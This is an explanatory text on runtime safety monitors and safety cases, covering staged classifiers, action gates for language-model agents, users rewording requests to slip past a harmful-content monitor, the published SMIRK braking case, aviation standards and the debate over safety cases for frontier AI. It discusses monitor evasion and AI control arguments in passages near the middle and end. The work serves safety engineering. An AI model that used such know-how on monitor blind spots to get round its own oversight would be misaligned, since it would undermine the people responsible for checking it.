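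Choosing what to count as one case is just as important. If an agent makes ten safe attempts at a task, and each has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Gao therefore calibrates on whole tasks, as Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on whole answers.

A language model computes its activations from the text it receives, so they are not an independent source of evidence. They contain no information that is absent from the text, although a small probe may extract the information more easily from the activations. If the model misreads a request, its activations may reflect the misreading, just as noise disturbed both the runway detector and its internal monitor.

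### Cascades and fixed gates

A probe that uses little compute can screen every request and pass the suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Schirmer and colleagues list escalating to a stronger verifier or a human reviewer among the possible responses to an alarm.

Suppose the first stage performs like Gao's monitor of high-stakes requests, which caught 74% of them at a 10% false-alarm target. Suppose also that a larger classifier then checks the flagged requests, confirming 95% of the dangerous ones and clearing 99% of the safe ones. Together, the two stages catch about 70% of dangerous requests and raise false alarms on only 0.1% of safe ones, while the larger classifier runs on about a tenth of the traffic. Improving the larger classifier can't raise detection above 74%, because it never receives the requests that the first stage misses. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold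 and accept many false alarms, which the second stage can remove.

Fixed rules work better outside the cascade, where they can check every action. They suit language-model agents that change records or make bookings, because software can compare each action with a written policy. It is harder to write a rule for judging whether a paragraph is harmful or whether a face looks tired.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested four such gates on an inexpensive model that uses software tools. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The share completed correctly on all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%, so the gates also made the agent more consistent. But they left most tasks unsolved, because a gate can block a forbidden action without supplying the right one. Because a rule that always gives the same decision can be wrong every time, the researchers also compared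 each blocked action with the correct solution to see whether the agent had needed it.

### When users adapt to the monitor

People who use a language model adapt to its monitor, whereas an obstacle such as a cow in a car park keeps the same shape after a car brakes. A nurse whose question about overdoses is refused will probably reword it, and someone seeking harmful instructions has a stronger reason to keep trying. The requests that reach the monitor therefore depend on what it blocked earlier.

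This breaks exchangeability by design. Suppose the monitor misses 2% of one kind of harmful request, which makes up 90% of the total, and 32% of a second kind, which makes up the other 10%. The overall miss rate is 5%. If users whose requests fail switch to the second kind until it makes up half of the total, the miss rate rises to 17%, although the monitor has not changed. Reweighting the old cases would not help for long, because a new threshold could change the proportions again.

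When people change their requests in response to a monitor, its measured miss rate describes how it performed on a particular set of requests but can't be used as a forecast. For example, the conversations used to test Llama Guard come from a 2022 dataset, and Llama Guard appeared in 2023, so the people who wrote them were responding to a language model without this monitor. They might have written different requests if Llama Guard had been blocking them.

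Repeated attempts make the rate per request even less informative. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, ten attempts have a 40% chance of at least one success. For a harm that needs only one success, the firm should measure misses per person or per campaign, as Gao measures false alarms per task.

Limits on false alarms may be more reliable, because most ordinary users have little reason to study the monitor. But the safe cases can change too, since the nurse's reworded question may look more like a harmful request than the original did. Adaptive conformal methods do not solve the problem, because they need feedback to correct themselves and get none from a harmful answer that nobody notices.

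A firm can get more relevant evidence by testing the monitor with people who see its decisions and can change their requests in response, and by repeating the test after every change to the monitor. The firm can also limit what the language model can do. For example, a gate that blocks every payment above €100 works however the request is worded, as long as the software reads the amount correctly and no payment can bypass the gate. This guarantee holds regardless of how often users make each kind of request, but it covers only payments.

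## How does a safety case argue that the combination is safe enough?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted them. A gate that blocks payments above €100 is easy to defend because its guarantee is narrow. A haulage firm that installs a three-layer monitor has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, even though two of the layers can be wrong in ways that nobody can rule out.

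### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the buzzer sounds within 0.2 seconds of the rule firing". Evidence is something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report or a proof. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a report of 1,000 successful bench tests supports the buzzer claim only if the lorries run the same software on the same hardware as in the tests, so the argument has to include that premise.

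Engineers often draw the case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim is at the top, smaller claims branch out below it, and each branch ends in evidence. Notes at the side record assumptions. A reviewer who doubts one piece of evidence can trace which claims depend on it.

Kläs and colleagues define "acceptably safe" using two criteria together. The first is a numerical target for the probability of a dangerous failure. The second is the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a developer to keep reducing risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. They use both because a target can be easy to meet. If people have always tolerated a risk, a warning that often fails to sound is still better than none, so a loose target may be enough. For example, drowsiness warnings can win EU approval while missing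 more than half of drowsy episodes. The second criterion still requires the developer to fix whatever it reasonably can.

### Six premises for a three-layer monitor

Suppose the firm claims that at most 16% of dangerously drowsy minutes will pass without a response that prevents harm. Its argument has six premises, with figures invented for the example:

1. The firm has identified every hazard that the monitor must handle.
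2. Inside the operational design domain (ODD), the risk model misses at most 10% of dangerous minutes.
3. At most 2% of dangerous minutes fall outside the ODD, and the monitor detects at least half of those.
4. The buzzer rule fires whenever the lorry is moving at 20 km/h or more and the driver's eyes have been closed or off the road for three seconds.
5. The rule catches at least half of the dangerous minutes that the model misses inside the ODD.
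6. When the monitor responds, the response prevents harm in at least 90% of cases.

The premises combine as follows, on the cautious assumption that the model and the rule catch nothing outside the ODD:

| How a dangerous minute gets through | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD, missed by model and rule | 0.98 × 0.10 × 0.50 | 4.9% |
| Outside the ODD, undetected | 0.02 × 0.50 | 1.0% |
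| Detected, but the response fails | 0.941 × 0.10 | 9.4% |
| Total | | 15.3% |

Writing out the argument shows the firm where to spend its money. A perfect risk model would lower the total only to 10.9%, because the response would still fail in one out of ten detected cases.

**The hazard list.** The usual evidence for the first premise is a hazard analysis by people with different expertise, incident records, and a hazard log that lists who must deal with each entry. This evidence can't show that the list is complete, and the reviewers may share the developers' blind spots. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends that outside experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that reviewers hear both sides.

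To support a claim about the model's miss rate, the firm needs to test the model on independent dangerous cases that weren't used in training, and calculate a statistical upper bound on the rate. The result applies to the drivers, cameras and labels in the test, and a new fleet may differ in all three. Even if the average miss rate is 10%, the rate may be much higher for drivers with narrow eyes.

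**Departures from the ODD.** Journey records and expert judgment can support an estimate of how often lorries leave the stated conditions. Tests of simple checks, such as comparing the lorry's position with a map, can support an estimate of how often they detect a departure.

Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, object that people write the ODD in human terms, while a network processes arrays of numbers. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, are not necessarily hard for the network, and vice versa. In their example, the object detector YOLOv5 labels street art on a building as a bus. A lorry could therefore be inside its written ODD but in conditions where its model does not work. They propose probing each network to find the conditions in which it works, then building monitors around the gaps. However, they are unsure how feasible this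 is, and retraining could move the gaps.

Code review and tests at the rule's limits can support the fourth premise, but they do not check the gaze estimate, which is the weak point.

The fifth premise concerns common-cause failure. The best evidence for it is a count of the dangerous cases that the components missed together. This count is usually small, and it applies only to the versions tested.

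Timing measurements and trials with drivers can show how quickly an alarm sounds and how people react to it. But drivers in a trial know that someone is watching, so they may react faster than a driver who has been alone in a cab for hours at night. The 90% figure is also doubtful for unfamiliar images, because the lorry may then show only an "unavailable" notice, which does nothing to wake a driver.

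### Putting a number on leaving the ODD

Most published arguments give a measured failure rate for the model but treat runtime checks only in words. Kläs and colleagues put both into one bound:

P(unsafe) ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out − d_fail) + p_out × (1 − d_out).

In their stop-sign example, p_test is the upper bound on the recogniser's miss rate in testing, and p_out is the probability that the car is outside its intended conditions. The term d_fail is the share of misses that a runtime check catches, and d_out is the share of cases outside the intended conditions that the car detects. As in the uncertainty wrapper's formula, the second term assumes that the recogniser always fails outside the intended conditions.

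Kläs and colleagues suppose that driving outside Germany accounts for half of all out-of-ODD cases, and that a GPS check detects it 99% of the time. Other cases, such as redesigned signs in Germany, get no credit. The overall detection rate is therefore

d_out = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495.

With p_out at 0.0005, undetected departures contribute 0.0005 × 0.505, or about 0.00025, to the total risk. If p_test is 0.0025 and d_fail is 0.30, misses on German roads contribute 0.0025 × 0.6995, or about 0.00175. The sum is 0.002, which is exactly the target. (The formula gives the runtime check slightly too much credit, but the error here is less than one in two million.)

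An advanced OOD detector might flag a redesigned sign, but it gets no credit either, because Kläs and colleagues found no reasonable way to justify an absolute detection rate for such a detector. The GPS check avoids this problem because it detects one known departure whose frequency people can estimate. The lorry's support check should likewise get credit for detecting a covered lens, if the firm has tested that, but not for detecting unfamiliar faces in general.

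The 0.495 figure is only as accurate as the two estimates used to calculate it. p_out matters even more, and it is usually based partly on expert judgment. If the car were outside its intended conditions 0.4% of the time instead of 0.05%, undetected departures alone would exceed the target, so even a perfect recogniser could not bring the total below it.

The other detection rate, d_fail, comes from data. In the example, the runtime check catches 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%. The safety case uses only 30%, because that is the lower bound at 99.99% confidence.

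### How many tests would it take?

If a monitor misses a share p of dangerous cases, the chance that it catches all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is approximately

p ≤ 3/n.

To show that a monitor misses no more than 1 dangerous case in 10,000, a firm needs to test it on about 30,000 dangerous cases with no misses. With one miss, the test would only show a miss rate of at most about 1.6 in 10,000, and the firm would need roughly 47,000 cases in total to support the original claim.

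If one minute in 1,000 is dangerous, 30,000 dangerous minutes occur in about 500,000 hours of driving. But consecutive minutes from one tired driver are not independent, so 500,000 hours is too few. If drowsy spells last ten minutes and each counts as one case, the firm needs five million hours to collect 30,000 cases.

Valentin and colleagues cite a far stricter target from aviation, a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours for large transport aircraft. Confirming by testing alone that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure. Airlines make roughly forty million flights a year, so if each lasted two hours and carried the system, the test would take more than 37 years. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, therefore treats testing as only one part of verification.

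Even an achievable target is harder to demonstrate when test labels may be wrong. To meet the stop-sign target of a 0.2% miss rate with 99.99% confidence, a test on 100,000 images must produce fewer than 149 misses, although 0.2% of 100,000 is 200. If up to 0.1% of the labels may be wrong, there must be fewer than 64 misses.

With few test cases, a firm can use two layers to claim a much lower miss rate only if it assumes that the layers miss dangers independently. If each layer catches all of 300 dangerous cases, each has a miss rate below about 1 in 100, and multiplying those rates gives 1 in 10,000. But 300 cases are far too few to show that the layers' misses are independent.

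### SMIRK, a complete published case

Few companies publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system they built for a driving simulator. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately small: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

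SMIRK has all three layers:

1. A radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a learned detector, YOLOv5, looks for a pedestrian in the camera image.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. A rule engine applies sanity checks, such as that pedestrians do not fly.
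5. If the combined result passes, the car brakes at full force.

The support check and the rules can only prevent braking, so they reduce false alarms but add misses. In the lorry, by contrast, the rule can sound the buzzer by itself.

The hazard analysis found that the car might fail to brake for a pedestrian or might brake for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. They judged a missed pedestrian more severe but also more controllable, because the driver can still brake, whereas a driver has almost no chance to counteract ghost braking.

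The top claim is that the pedestrian detector and its checks meet their safety requirements within the ODD. Separate arguments cover the requirements, the data, the training, the testing and the integration into the car. Two formal inspections support the requirements and the data specification, and engineers who had not developed the model ran the final tests. The case explicitly assumes that the requirements themselves are correct.

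Those final tests used 208,884 images. They showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a construction worker, and cubes and pyramids, none of which had appeared in training.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
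| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone exceeded the limit on false detections. The support check cut them from 330 to 23 and rejected every cube and pyramid, but it raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Only about half of the 330 false detections were pyramids. Most of the others were children around whom the detector had drawn a badly fitting box, and braking for a child is correct. The check therefore missed about 17 more images of pedestrians for every pyramid it removed.

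Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but they compare the measured 2.3% with a limit of 3%. The detector alone would have met the requirement, and adding the support check made the system fail it.

The figures for each group also imply that one person, the construction worker, accounts for about 92% of the misses that the support check added. His clothes were probably unlike anything in the training data, which contained three adults in casual or business dress. A support check can thus remove protection from people whom the training data left out, as it might for a lorry driver with an eye patch. In SMIRK, such an error persists because an object that the check has rejected once stays rejected, whatever later images show.

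When the support check rejects a pedestrian, the fallback is to leave the braking to the driver. Borg and colleagues argue that this is acceptable, but it requires the driver to be watching the road, and driver monitors exist because nobody can assume that.

In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, the car always began braking as soon as the time to collision fell below four seconds, but it still hit the pedestrian in two of them. In one case, someone 20 metres away was running towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely reduced its speed. The car never braked for the shapes in 13 scenarios, or when the researchers repeated them with slightly altered values. Even if all 26 runs had been independent random samples, the 3/n rule would show only that ghost braking occurs in less than about 11% of such encounters.

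Borg and colleagues admit several other gaps:

- The autoencoder is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK switches it off for objects within 10 metres.
- The detector often misses pedestrians who are partly outside the image, and it struggles with distant children.
- Every pedestrian has the same simulated radar signature, and every shape has the same simplified one.
- The simulator contains almost nothing that the researchers did not add, so the system has seen few things that are not pedestrians.

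The SMIRK researchers say that nobody should use the system in a real vehicle. They didn't derive the safety case's limits from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries. The 93% limit comes from a worked example in the guidance they followed, and they then checked that it was workable for SMIRK. The argument also sets no limit on how often the detector and the autoencoder fail together, although both learned from the same images. Readers can find these weaknesses because the researchers published their requirements, counts and reasoning, which is a strong reason to publish such cases.

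### What standards and regulators ask of a monitor

SMIRK follows AMLAS, a process from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. AMLAS has six stages and produces 34 documents. In the deployment stage, developers record the errors they expect and argue that the system monitors for wrong inputs and outputs and responds acceptably. AMLAS lets them choose the monitor and set the required detection rate.

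The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It calls for an assurance argument and for safety measures that continue during operation. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO must later confirm, convert or withdraw. The central requirement of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is a safety case. UL 4600 also calls for developers to track safety performance indicators, which are measurements chosen to reveal that a claim in the case is no longer true. Neither document sets a universal detection rate for a support check.

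European aviation guidance is more specific about what to monitor, but much of it is still in draft. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, asks for monitoring of a model's input, output and internal representation of the situation in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers assistance to people and human–AI teaming. A proposed third issue adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and a more advanced level of automation.

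EASA has also begun to turn the guidance into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to each area of aviation. At a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) still presented NPA 2025-07 and the third issue as proposals. That month, Ryan (2026) described the agency in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* as moving towards domain-specific requirements.

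Developers also have to apply this guidance to their own system, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited help with turning assumptions about how an aircraft will operate into evidence about a network. Ryan and McDermid identified the same gap between the written ODD and the conditions in which a model works.

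### The dispute over safety cases for advanced AI

Developers of the most capable AI models have borrowed the safety case to argue that their systems will not cause a catastrophe. In an influential version by Clymer and colleagues, developers describe the whole system and its setting, then list unacceptable outcomes, such as a model's parameters leaving the company's servers. They justify their assumptions about the setting, divide the system into parts, and assess the risk from each part and from interactions between parts.

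A safety case can use four kinds of argument that an AI system won't cause a harmful outcome: the system is unable to cause it, other measures prevent the system from causing it, the system is trustworthy enough not to cause it, or credible AI advisers vouch for the system. Safety monitors belong to the second kind, which Clymer and colleagues call control. To support a control argument, testers assume that the model or its users will try to cause harm, look for ways around the monitor, and report finding none that work. The hardest step is showing that the testers are about as resourceful as the people who will attack the system later.

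Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, argue that this literature uses the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. Their main complaint is that many AI safety cases begin with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing wrong, whereas a traditional safety case begins with the design and records how each decision reduced a hazard. An aircraft, by comparison, is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests. They also criticise a published argument for claiming that a model poses no risk of new cyberattacks without explaining how the evidence supports that claim. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision already made.

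Clymer and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They focus on deployment but say that their framework could also apply to decisions about further training. They want auditors to keep checking a safety case after release and to revoke the system's certification if new evidence undermines the case. They propose adding risk cases because safety cases can distract people from looking for what might go wrong, as the official review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft found. Feakins and colleagues reply that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventor of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Neither point shows that a hostile second opinion would fail to find hazards that the safety case missed.

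The complaint about timing is stronger, and it applies to the lorry too. A firm that tests a finished drowsiness model cannot find out why its training data left out drivers in tinted glasses. If the firm had kept records from the start, someone would have had to justify the omission. But early records are not enough for a learned model. Engineers choose the shape of a turbine blade and can calculate the stress in it, but nobody chooses the individual numbers in a neural network, so its safety case has to rely more on tests after training than an engine's does. Feakins and colleagues' own example, which covers deception by AI models and help with weapons of mass destruction, follows the risks through development, deployment and later monitoring. It leaves the key results as "X%", so it shows how to organise the evidence but not whether enough evidence exists.

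Some AI researchers also object that safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason. Feakins and colleagues report that Greenblatt makes this argument and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The criticism is fair when a developer writes the safety case after deciding to release the product. But bad news is harder for a developer to ignore if the safety case states in advance which results would defeat each premise.

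### Revising the case from field data

Both sides agree that work on the safety case continues after a system enters service. In the engineering tradition, the duty to maintain the case lasts until the system is retired. This is difficult for a driver monitor because nobody records its most important errors, such as failing to warn a drowsy driver who then gets home safely.

The firm can still check premises that are easier to observe. Suppose it has 200 lorries, each on the road for ten hours a day. They produce 120,000 minutes of driving daily, and if dangerous minutes follow the same pattern as the rest, the third premise allows about 2,400 of them to fall outside the ODD. Position records and light sensors show that the true number is 9,600, or 8%, because a new contract has sent many lorries onto country roads. With the other premises unchanged, the calculation becomes:

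- 0.92 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 4.6% missed inside the ODD;
- 0.08 × 0.50 = 4.0% undetected outside it;
- 0.914 × 0.10 = 9.1% detected, but with a response that fails.

The total is 17.7%, so the claim of at most 16% no longer holds, although no one has reported an accident and the monitor works as before. The firm could keep those lorries on motorways, or tell their drivers that the monitor does not cover country roads. It could also collect new data and retrain the model, but it would then have to remeasure the miss rate, the support check's detection rate and the overlap with the buzzer rule before restoring the claim.
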